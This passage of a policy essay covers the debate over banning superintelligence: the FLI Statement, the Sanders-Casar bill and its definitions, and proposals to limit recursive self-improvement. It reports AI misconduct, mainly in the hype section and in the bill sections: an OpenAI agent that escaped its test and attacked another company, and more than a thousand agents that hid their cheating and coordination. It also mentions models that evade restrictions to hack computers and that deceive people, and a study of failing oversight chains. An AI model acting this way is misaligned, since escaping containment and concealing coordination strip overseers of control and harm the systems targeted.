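Some signatories openly supported the Statement's general direction rather than its exact wording. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have written it differently but signed anyway to avoid quarrelling over small differences. The host of another podcast that carried the debate said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* that he had signed because he opposed a rush to superintelligence, especially through recursive self-improvement.

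Signatures collected this way help show how many people are worried but, as Ball noticed, are less useful for drafting a law. He predicted that many signatories had vaguer concerns than Tegmark's, and Tegmark, who had talked to many of them, agreed that their reasons differed. Admiral Mullen saw losing control of an AI as a national security threat like any other, while some religious leaders objected to atheists building a new god. An admiral who would accept superintelligence once engineers could control it would want a different law from a pastor who would still object.

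### Whether anyone could show that it is safe

If researchers have to build a superintelligence to test it, as Ball claimed, nobody could meet the Statement's first condition while the ban was in force.

Other dangerous technologies give some reason to doubt this. Tegmark said that American law requires the builder of a nuclear reactor to calculate, before starting work, that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years. According to a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, some scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They calculated before the test that this was extremely unlikely, and they were right.

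But physicists already understood a lot about nuclear reactions. No comparable theory predicts what a very capable AI system will do, and Ball doubts that there will be one. In his 2026 essay *2023*, about the year he formed his views, Ball described alignment as something people "muddle through", continually improving it without ever solving it. If he is right, scientists might never reach the consensus that the signatories asked for, and the conditional prohibition would become permanent.

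Simeon thought developers could prove safety beforehand. Mowshowitz, although he had signed, did not think anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe. He wanted developers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as engineers usually do. This standard is more plausible, and the Statement allows it, because scientists can agree without proof that something will be done safely. It is also compatible with Ball's muddling through, since years of work on weaker systems could gradually bring scientists to that agreement.

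Tegmark had already tried to estimate the risk from a system that does not exist. With three students at MIT, he studied a method in which people supervise a slightly more capable AI, which supervises a more capable one, and so on up to superintelligence. He said that in their most optimistic scenario, control failed 92% of the time. The figure depends on assumptions about how well each supervisor can oversee a stronger system. Researchers can test those assumptions on existing models, so they can do more before anyone builds a superintelligence than Ball's argument implies.

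### How powerful it would be

Shapira thought the whole disagreement stemmed from how likely each man considered a catastrophe. Ball put the chance of AI systems taking over and killing large numbers of people at "0.01% or something like that". Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments did nothing. The two estimates are for slightly different events, since people could lose control and survive, but that difference can't account for a gap of several thousandfold.

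Ball expects machines more intelligent than people within a decade, but he argues in his essay that intelligence is not the only thing that limits what anyone can do. He imagines a dry planet about to get rain, and a superintelligence asked to predict exactly where its rivers and lakes will be in 50 years. He thinks it could not do better than wait and see. Science and business are often like this, because people learn by running experiments, which cost money and take time. Much useful knowledge is also missing from the internet. The chipmaker TSMC, for example, relies on knowledge that no single employee has.

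Ball expects that even a hostile superintelligence would fail to take over the world, because doing so would require capital, secret information and success in many unpredictable situations. He says he would support a ban if he believed an AI could invent advanced nanotechnology almost overnight.

*What if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that an AI doesn't have to be all-knowing to defeat people, only better than they are. A reader who commented under Ball's essay similarly argued that predicting rivers is far harder than doing every job in the economy, which people already do without being able to make such predictions. This seems right, and it makes Ball's example much weaker. His point about experiments is stronger, because people would have more time to notice what an AI was doing if it had to wait for results, though they would also have to be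 able to stop it.

Ball's own estimate of 0.01% may not support his conclusion either. It equals one in 10,000, the yearly limit Tegmark quoted for a reactor meltdown. Spread over many years, it is a smaller yearly risk, but a meltdown doesn't kill a large part of humanity. Someone who accepted Ball's estimate could still want safety rules at least as strict as those for reactors.

### China and the cost of waiting

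An American ban would not bind other countries. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* predicts that research would move to countries with fewer rules and give China a monopoly, while North Korea, terrorists and criminals worked in secret. Marcus also thought that a permanent American ban would certainly leave the country behind. Ball said a country would do itself great harm by slowing down when others don't, and he doubted that governments could agree to slow down together.

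Tegmark answered that there are two races. One is for economic and military dominance, which a country can win with powerful tools it controls. The other is to be first to release a superintelligence that nobody can control, which he called a "suicide race". He did not expect the Chinese Communist Party to enter the second race, because he thought it would never let a company build something that might overthrow the party.

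Tegmark's evidence was a story from Elon Musk, who said he had warned senior Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence would end up running China. Tegmark added that China rolled out its first AI regulations within a month of the warning. The story is second-hand, and China had regulated recommendation algorithms since 2022, so Musk cannot have prompted the first rules. Alibaba's chief executive also announced publicly in September 2025 that superintelligence was the company's ultimate goal, which suggests that the government did not mind his saying so. However, the head of Z.ai, another Chinese developer, signed the Statement.

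The objection holds only if the first country to build a superintelligence could control it. In that case, coming second would be a disaster, but if nobody could control it, coming first would be no better. Tristan Harris, a signatory who campaigns against harmful technology, made this argument and cited an agreement between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden to keep AI out of nuclear command as evidence that the two countries can cooperate when both see the danger. That agreement is a modest precedent, however, because it did not require either side to give up anything it badly wanted.

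A treaty would also need inspectors who could tell what a data centre was doing. Kaplan said that assuming large data centres exist to build superintelligence is like assuming every speedboat off South America carries drugs. Scher acknowledged that it would be hard to distinguish dangerous AI work from harmless work.

Waiting would have drawbacks even without competitors. In ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), the think tank's president, Daniel Castro, called banning advances in AI a "profound mistake" that would give up medical breakthroughs and lower prices. Tegmark thought controllable tools could supply most of these benefits, and gave self-driving cars and AlphaFold as examples. He would rather have superintelligence safely in 20 years than unsafely in three. The recent proofs in mathematics make his claim about tools harder to judge,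 since they came from general-purpose models rather than specialised tools like AlphaFold.

The leading companies seem to have made no formal reply to the Statement, but many of their employees later used the argument about competition to ask for help in slowing down. The 1,386 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One commented that pacing would work only if countries did it together. By November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a law to slow the most advanced work. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), safety experts warned that the law would still allow dangerous progress, and Representative Greg Casar continued to call for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". By then, company leaders had accepted that competition was a problem, but they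 did not see a prohibition as the solution.

### Hype and present harms

Some critics thought the Statement took the companies' boasts too seriously. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna discussed it near the end of a late October 2025 episode of their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. Bender described it as another pause letter from people who were probably feeling "a little bit neglected by the media and needed some attention". This is a guess about FLI's motives, and even if it were correct, it wouldn't make the signatories wrong.

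The rest of the episode explains Bender and Hanna's complaint better. They had spent most of the hour on things AI was already doing, such as medical tools that play down the symptoms of women and ethnic minorities, police microphones that listen for human distress, and a San Francisco chatbot that gave people living in vehicles wrong answers about a parking ban. These problems have identifiable victims, and banning superintelligence would not change any of them. They returned to the subject when Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with Tegmark, which *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) presented as another step in Sanders's "descent into doomerism".

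Critics had made this charge before the Statement. After the Center for AI Safety's 2023 warning about extinction, the writer Douglas Rushkoff compared the executives who had signed it to people shouting "hold me back!", according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. In spring 2023, the AI Now Institute said FLI's pause letter distracted from urgently needed regulation.

Rushkoff's comparison fits the Statement less well. An executive who warns that his product might end the world makes it sound powerful and gives up nothing. The heads of the leading American companies did not sign the Statement, which called for prohibiting what several of them had promised investors. FLI did repeat the companies' claim that they might build superintelligence within a decade, which could help them raise money, but asking the government to stop the project would be a strange way to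 advertise it.

*Humanity in the Age of AI*, a December 2025 paper, makes a more substantial argument. It looks for three things that the catastrophic scenarios require: sustained recursive self-improvement, strategic awareness in an autonomous AI, and lethal misalignment that nobody can correct. It finds none of them in the record from 2023 to 2025, calls current models narrow, and concludes that talk of extinction is mainly an ideological distraction.

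The word "narrow" now looks less accurate, given what general-purpose models did in mathematics and software within a year. The absence of the phenomena is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the signatories wanted a ban before such things happened. If regulators waited to observe lethal misalignment that nobody can correct, they would be too late to prevent it.

Kaplan argued that the fear was misplaced, citing the OpenAI agent that escaped from its test and attacked another company in July 2026. He noted that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and told the model to look for complex ways to attack, and that once free, it finished its task and reported the results. To him, this showed that AI has no goals of its own. But Tegmark's fear doesn't require an AI that "wakes up". An agent that breaks into computers its developers never meant it to touch, because doing so helps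 with its task, is out of their control until they notice.

A signatory writing in Asia Times answered the charge of hype by arguing that superintelligence was a strategic goal backed by hundreds of billions of dollars and some of the best researchers. That investment shows that the companies are trying to build it, which is all FLI had claimed, but not that they will succeed. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in September 2026, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligence but that the attempt can still do damage.

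The two camps disagree less about who should decide than their tone suggests. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes an essay in Noema magazine, which argues that AI's future should not belong to those who "warn most loudly of gods or monsters". The essay argues that the public should govern the technology democratically. FLI's signatories also asked for strong public buy-in, but only for superintelligence, while the essay's demand would also cover the chatbots and police microphones.

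## Superintelligence in bills and government declarations

A US Senate bill mentioned "artificial superintelligence" three weeks before FLI published the Statement. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would require the energy secretary to run a programme to evaluate advanced AI. According to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, the programme would have to assess the potential for AI systems "to reach artificial superintelligence" and recommend ways to manage or prevent it, "including potential nationalization". Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and would face a fine of $1 million a day for deploying a system without complying.

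The Statement itself was quoted in a bill in March 2026. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* on 25 March to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws protecting the public from AI. A draft from the day before, on the website of the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), quotes the Statement's demand with both of its conditions, after a passage from FLI's 2023 pause letter. It attributes the demand to Hinton, Bengio and "other technology leaders", which leaves out the clergy, the admiral and the celebrities whom FLI had worked to recruit. Sanders quoted the Statement as evidence that experts were worried, but the ban he proposed was on construction, which inspectors can identify without a definition of superintelligence.

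Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that by September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States were trying to ban superintelligence outright. The British MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill as a private member's bill, a type that seldom becomes law without government support. The American bill came from Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus.

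### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. They wanted to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control", according to the press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The announcement also cited the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand agents took part and tried to hide their cheating and coordination.

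Under the bill, a system is artificial superintelligence if it meets either of two tests. The first, as described in the one-page summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September, covers any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

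The sponsors seem to have made the ability test stricter before they introduced the bill by removing the word "match". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the bill text as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The Associated Press report *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (ABC News, 2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also describe systems that exceed human cognition, not ones that match it. All three descriptions are reporters' paraphrases.

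The bill also prohibits systems that are not superintelligent by either test. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them, and using it only inside the company counts as deployment. Between them, Reason and Roll Call describe these five:

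- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping with the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving people
- modifying its own functions

Apart from the research trait and self-modification, the list is close to the "dangerous capabilities" that Anderljung and colleagues used to define frontier AI in 2023: weapons, cyberattacks and evading control through deception. Much of what Sanders and Casar would prohibit is therefore frontier AI in its original sense, although they use "superintelligence" in the title.

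A separate rule would pause the development of "advanced AI", which the sponsors' longer summary defines as systems trained on 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, according to Stan. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. The kind of chip AI companies were buying in 2023 performs roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training, so ten thousand of them would reach the threshold in 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>18</sup>) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Outside estimates put GPT-4 above the threshold, so the pause would start at about the level proposed in FLI's 2023 letter.

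A company can calculate how much computing it will use to train a model before training starts, when the model's abilities cannot yet be tested. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to what the finished model can do, and it becomes a worse one each year because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount.

The pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so a president could not speed up AI development by leaving the department unstaffed. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would submit their plans to the department before development and get its final approval before releasing anything to the public. The department, advised by a board of experts, would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence,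 and would work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence abroad.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the one-page summary calls "the corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolving the company.

Signatories of FLI's Statement wanted a ban on superintelligence that could end once scientists agreed and the public consented. The bill from Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence permanently, while its pause on lesser systems would end when officials had finished setting up an agency. Any later Congress could still repeal the law, which would be one way for the public to show its buy-in.

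Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill in a statement to the Associated Press. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should gamble on the outcome. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, expected the current path to end in an existential catastrophe. He supported a ban "for the foreseeable future", which sounds more like the Statement's conditional prohibition than the bill's permanent one.

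Some people who share the sponsors' worries disagreed with their approach. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the two men with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach". Marcus, who had recommended an AI agency to the Senate in 2023, could see arguments for a temporary pause, perhaps one lasting several years. He did not object to Sanders's tweet announcing the bill, which mentioned only a global pause, but he objected to the rest of the bill.

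The bill, S. 5493, had not become law by December 2026. The Associated Press gave it "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress. That Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will expire. Democrats will then control both houses, so Sanders and Casar can reintroduce the bill with better prospects, but it would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

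### One model, several definitions

Consider an imaginary model from late 2026. It proves new theorems in mathematics and finishes software projects that would take a skilled engineer several days, but it is bad at some ordinary things, such as keeping a small shop in stock for a month or noticing that a customer has lost interest. Suppose someone scores it on 100 cognitive tasks that cover most of what people do with their minds:

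- On 10 tasks it is far better than any person.
- On 20 it beats a skilled professional but not the best in the world.
- On 40 it does about as well as a skilled professional.
- On 30 it does worse than an ordinary adult.

The numbers are invented, but a profile this uneven is realistic.

The Statement's preamble describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This model does so on 10 of 100 tasks and would have to do so on perhaps 95 to fit that description.

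Under the sponsors' summary of 3 September, the model is a superintelligence because it matches or exceeds professionals on 70 of 100 tasks, which is surely a broad range. It would probably still qualify if it did far worse, since 20 tasks drawn from law, translation, programming and mathematics are arguably a broad range too, and the summary sets no limit on how badly a system may do at everything else. A model could therefore be illegal as a superintelligence even if it failed 80 tasks and was no better than a competent person at the other 20.

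The two definitions differ in three ways. The Statement requires a machine to outperform humans by a large margin, while the summary requires it only to match them. The Statement compares the machine with every human, so the best person at each task sets the standard, whereas the summary mentions only "human" performance. The Statement also covers "essentially all" tasks, far more than the summary's "a broad range". The summary's test is easier to meet than even the usual definition of AGI, which requires a machine to match people at most tasks. GPT-4 did well enough on professional exams in 2023 that a prosecutor could have argued it met the summary's test.

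With the version that Stan describes, whether the model is a superintelligence depends on which human it is compared with under the law. It qualifies if the comparison is with an ordinary adult, whom it beats on 70 tasks, which is most of them, but not if the comparison is with a skilled professional, whom it beats on only 30. A court would have to choose between the two, and somebody could go to prison as a result.

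The test about power is harder to apply, because no evaluator can let a system try to disempower humanity. A system that can't run a shop would probably also fail to carry out a coup. In the July attack, agents planned, coordinated and hid what they did, but their target was one company's computers. The test has an advantage over the Statement's definition, since it could cover a system without general intelligence. A machine that was superb at designing viruses and operating a laboratory, but useless at everything else, might be able to destroy humanity without being a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

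The precursor traits are easier to attain. A model that finishes long software projects and does original mathematics can speed up AI research, which consists largely of software and mathematics. It can also deceive people, if playing a liar in a story or bluffing at poker counts as deception.

| Definition | Is the imaginary model covered? |
|---|---|
| The Statement's preamble | No, by a wide margin |
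| Bill, ability test, summary of 3 September | Yes |
| Bill, ability test, as introduced (in Stan's paraphrase) | Yes if compared with an ordinary adult, no if compared with a professional |
| Bill, power to disempower humanity | Probably not, though nobody could test it directly |
| Bill, precursor traits | Yes, on at least one trait |
| Pause on advanced AI (10<sup>25</sup> operations) | Almost certainly |

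Raising the ability test from "match" to "exceed" therefore made little practical difference. Anyone who owned this model would break the law because of its precursor traits, whichever human the court chose for comparison.

### Whether the bill would criminalise existing AI

Reason made this criticism in November 2026 by quoting the bill's sponsors, who said in a September press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursors. If the press release is accurate, the leading companies already have systems that the bill would prohibit. Dean Ball had correctly predicted in 2025 that any statutory definition would cover systems most people want.

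The article also objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. This objection is weaker, because laws on nuclear material and explosives do the same; waiting for the harm would defeat their purpose. The sponsors had nuclear weapons in mind when they set the penalties. A more serious problem is that customers pay for the abilities the bill lists, whereas uranium has few other uses. A model that can write any software can write software for training AI, and its developer could not easily remove only that ability.

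The penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. A researcher who thought a new model might greatly accelerate AI research, and trained it to find out, could be committing a crime. But companies are hardly ever sure that a model will have this effect, so without this provision a company could escape prosecution by saying it had not been sure.

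Neither sponsor seems to have answered the article, but two of their earlier statements partly address it. Casar told reporters in September that the bill would not pause all AI, and he was enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs from AI. Under the one-page summary, officials would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests that the sponsors expected companies to repair some existing models instead of destroying them. But a ban on possession leaves companies little time for repairs unless the law grants it. The sponsors may not mind that the bill covers current systems, since they believe that the industry has already lost control of its models and would be unlikely to exempt them.

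### The words governments chose

Donald Trump used the word more loosely than either sponsor, applying it to all AI, including existing products, with no threshold of capability. At the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, he said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", Roll Call reported. He then said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. He also repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" the technology.

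A group of other heads of state issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* that month, and 22 countries issued a declaration on human control of AI. Both names refer to control, which Trump had rejected as a globalist scheme. "Frontier AI models" also echoes the term that officials settled on at Bletchley Park in 2023. A president can use either term without making predictions about superintelligence, but neither specifies a level of ability at which anyone should stop.

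FLI's headline about the events at the UN called them a response to a "superintelligence race". That may well be a fair account of why the leaders were worried. The companies were racing, and several of them said superintelligence was the goal. On the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, the companies' chief executives were also asking the UN to act, according to the headline of Barrett (2026), *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. But in the name of the heads of state's appeal, the governments used the term that officials and companies already shared, not FLI's.

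Members of Congress who wanted an agreement with China mostly avoided naming the technology. Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington that same week. Sanders urged the two presidents to ban superintelligence, while Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for "basic inspections and safety standards". Khanna's request is much narrower, and inspectors could carry it out without agreeing on a definition of superintelligence.

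### The turn to recursive self-improvement

By the autumn of 2026, several of the people trying to slow AI down were concentrating on the process that might lead to superintelligence. Their reason follows from I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. Someone who wants to prevent the explosion could try to interrupt that loop without having to define exactly what it would produce.

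Barrett (2026) reported in *AI is now building its own successor* that two of the leading laboratories had disclosed in mid-September that AI was increasingly building its own next version. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

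The estimate implies a rough minimum for AI's contribution. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2 and more than half of that increase came from AI, the rate without that contribution would have been below 1.5. AI therefore made progress at least a third faster (2 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.33). The effect may have been considerably larger, since researchers were already using some AI in the earlier period.

Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) the next day. In an interview released on 11 November, he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on this one subject would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might win Republican support. He wanted it to apply "until we have better control on the situation", according to the passage that Reason links to. The prohibition would therefore be conditional, and in that respect his narrower idea is closer to the Statement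 than the bill he had introduced seven weeks earlier was.

FLI had also turned to recursive self-improvement in its September 2026 statements. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of the companies doing it, addressed the subject in November. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* opposes a general pause but outlines a law for the leading laboratories. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. It would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a voluntary version of this rule, waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research.

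The wait acts directly on Good's loop, and it matters more as the loop gets faster. If a company needs 300 days to go from one generation of models to the next, a 90-day wait could stretch that to 390 days, or 30% longer. If AI had cut the cycle to 30 days, the same wait could stretch it to 120, four times as long. These are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait. Such a rule would delay companies little while progress is slow and much more in an intelligence explosion, when its supporters most want the extra time. It would not stop anyone from eventually building a superintelligence.

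A ban on recursive self-improvement would delay superintelligence but not completely prevent it, since human researchers could in principle develop it by themselves.

### Is it easier to define and detect?

When asked how a ban would work, Casar referred to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason, the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it. The closest thing to a definition is the first precursor trait, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

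"Greatly" is not easy to measure. Suppose researchers spend 80% of a project writing code and 20% waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the coding twice as fast, the project takes 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.6 of the time it used to, a speed-up of about 1.7. If AI makes the coding a hundred times as fast, the project takes 0.208 of the time, a speed-up of 4.8. The speed-up can never reach 5, because the experiments take as long as before. The company could truthfully tell a regulator either that AI had made its coding a hundred times as fast or that AI had made the project almost five times as fast, and it would presumably prefer to report the lower figure.

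Definitions of self-improvement vary almost as much as definitions of superintelligence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as AI development that is "itself accelerated by AI" and finds early signs of it in current systems. That definition is broad enough to include a programmer at an AI company accepting a coding assistant's suggestion. The opposite extreme is a closed loop, in which AI systems choose the experiments, run them and train their successors while people only watch. Most work at the laboratories in 2026 fell between these extremes.

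A law would also have to choose between banning systems with the capacity to accelerate AI research and banning the practice of using them for it. The September bill bans the capacity, so it covers a coding model even when a bank uses it to fix payroll software. A ban on the practice would apply only to people who used the model to build better models. That would answer most of Reason's complaint about ordinary products, but it would criminalize how the leading laboratories now work. Amodei's wait restricts the practice, and Casar's remark that Congress "cannot just allow RSI to go unabated" suggests that he was thinking of the practice too.

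AI self-improvement is probably easier to detect than superintelligence, which cannot be inspected because it does not exist. Self-improvement is happening now, in a small number of companies that keep records of which agents wrote which code and how much computing power each experiment used. An inspector with access to those records could learn a good deal about it, and METR has shown that outsiders can at least estimate its effect.

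However, the inspector would need to be inside the company. A coding agent does much the same thing whether it is writing an online shop or a training program, and it is hard to see from outside what the code is for. Companies could also move the work to contractors or to another country. Evaluators inside the laboratories, as Amodei proposes, would help with his own company and its American competitors, but not with a laboratory abroad.

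His waiting period is the easiest of these rules to check, since it depends mainly on the date a company finished a model and the date its researchers first used it to build the next one. Someone must still judge whether the new model is "much stronger" than the old one, but that requires comparing its ability only with its predecessor's, not with every human being's.

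## Who sets the vocabulary of AI

I. J. Good defined "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, but hardly anyone now uses the term. "Superintelligence" means much the same thing, and by 2026 it was in the name of a Meta laboratory and the title of a Senate bill. The person who invents a term has little control over whether others use it. People may avoid a term if using it would lose them votes, investors or the respect of their colleagues.

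Some people think companies set the vocabulary of AI through money and news coverage. Critics may also have some power if they can use a company's own word to argue against it, and governments can write definitions into law and name institutions. Perhaps nobody controls a term once it has spread.

### Counting the words

The best evidence would be a monthly count of "superintelligence", "AGI" and "frontier AI" in the same set of texts from 2022 to 2026, but nobody seems to have published one.

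The closest is The Motley Fool's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026). The Motley Fool, an investment-advice company, searched company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from January 2023 to 14 October 2026. It looked for "artificial general intelligence", "AGI", "superintelligence", "superintelligent" and "artificial superintelligence", and counted a company only if it used one of these terms about its own risks, products, strategy, spending, investments or contracts. It found 29 such companies, 21 of which started using the terms this way after June 2025.

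Eight companies adopted the terms in the first 30 months, and 21 did so in the next fifteen and a half. The rate rose about fivefold, from 0.27 companies a month (8 ÷ 30) to 1.35 (21 ÷ 15.5). Meta announced its superintelligence laboratory on 30 June 2025, so most of the companies adopted the terms after the best-known company announcements.

This doesn't show that the announcements caused it. AI improved a great deal over the same period, and companies were writing more about AI of every kind. Among the 515 companies in the S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100 stock indexes, the proportion mentioning AI in annual reports rose from 36% in 2023 to 85% in 2025. The headline figures also combine AGI with superintelligence, so they don't show which word spread. Nor do they separate companies that started using the terms before the Statement from those that started after it.

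In annual reports filed in 2026, 437 of those 515 companies mentioned AI, but only Meta used any of the five terms.

The available count for earnings calls covers only the term "AI". Estrada (2025) reported in *Earnings calls citing ‘AI’ surge in 2025 as ‘uncertainty’ mentions fade* that the financial data company FactSet found the term on 306 calls by S&P 500 companies between 15 September and 4 December 2025.

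| Where people used the words | Closest count | "Superintelligence" and "AGI" | "Frontier AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC filings, January 2023 to October 2026 | The Motley Fool | 29 companies, 21 of them after June 2025 | No figure |
| S&P 500 earnings calls, late 2025 | FactSet, in Estrada | No figure, only "AI" | No figure |
| News | None known | No figure | No figure |
| Search interest | None known | No figure | No figure |
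| Research papers | None known | No figure | No figure |
| Congressional records | None known | No figure | No figure |

Anyone trying to fill the gaps would have to be careful with "AGI", which also stands for "adjusted gross income", a line on every American tax return. A simple search of congressional records would pick up decades of tax bills, and Google searches for the term presumably rise every spring, when tax returns are due.

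Nobody can therefore say from published counts whether the Statement made people use "superintelligence" more, or whether "frontier AI" gained or lost ground.

### What theories of naming predict

A frame presents a subject in a way that draws attention to some parts of it and away from others. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) applies this idea to journalism, looking for the most prominent stories about data and AI and considering how they influence political agendas. "Frontier" draws attention to which model is ahead, "superintelligence" to what a machine could do, and "pro-human" to the people it might affect. If framing matters most, campaigners should change their words when they want to shift the public's attention, even if their demands stay the same.

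Sociologists who study technological expectations focus on what a promise does. A company that promises a new technology attracts money, staff and legitimacy, which make it more likely to deliver. On this view, the people closest to building a technology also get to define it, because few others can see it. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, found this pattern in Altman's essay *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Both men make prophecies after denying that they are prophets, present AGI as inevitable, acknowledge risks without changing their plans, and imply that companies like theirs are indispensable.

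On this account, outsiders will adopt the leading companies' terms. But Amodei told the same kind of story as Altman while avoiding "AGI", so a company may be able to shape expectations without getting anyone to use a particular word. Barkett acknowledges that analysing the two essays cannot show how readers received them.

Vague promises also survive disappointment better than specific ones, according to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025). A product with a narrow purpose, such as insulin, either works or doesn't, and it is hard to recover from a failure. When a technology with vague uses disappoints, its promoters can rename it or change what they expect of it. In the extreme case, "deep hype", the promise is so large and so distant that nobody can check it. On this account, companies will adopt a new term when the old promise disappoints.

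The theory fits Meta well. Its Llama 4 models disappointed people in the spring of 2025, and by the end of June it had replaced "AGI" with "superintelligence". The theory fits the industry's later record less well, because people could check some of the promises. For example, Altman's forecast of novel insights in 2026 came true.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six traps for researchers. One is the "illusion of consensus", in which people assume they share a goal because they share a word. Another is the "goal lottery", in which incentives or luck lead a field to adopt a goal with little scientific or social merit. They want researchers to pursue several specific goals instead of AGI.

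The most successful prediction is that a popular term will hide disagreement among everyone who uses it, including critics. Altman, Zuckerberg and Suleyman meant different things by "superintelligence", and so did the people who signed a statement against it. The "goal lottery" prediction is harder to test, because almost any popular word could have become popular by luck.

### Money and news coverage

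The filings and the press coverage both give some support to the view that companies set the terms. Journalists noticed the change quickly, and their coverage can spread a word even when it mocks it. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh, in *AI*, quotes a Bloomberg article that called "superintelligence" Silicon Valley's new favourite buzzword and described the change as "AGI inflation".

Tech Policy Press' *We need to talk about how we talk about AI* complains more broadly that the media let companies choose the terminology for everything AI does. Companies say that their systems "reason" and "hallucinate", and reporters repeat it. "Intelligence" is another of these terms. A campaigner who wants to ban superintelligence has already accepted that the danger is a kind of intelligence, which some critics of the industry would dispute. Universities may also help spread the companies' terms.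 Slashdot quotes the Noema essay's charge that academics who write papers on AGI timelines are "reinforcing industry narratives".

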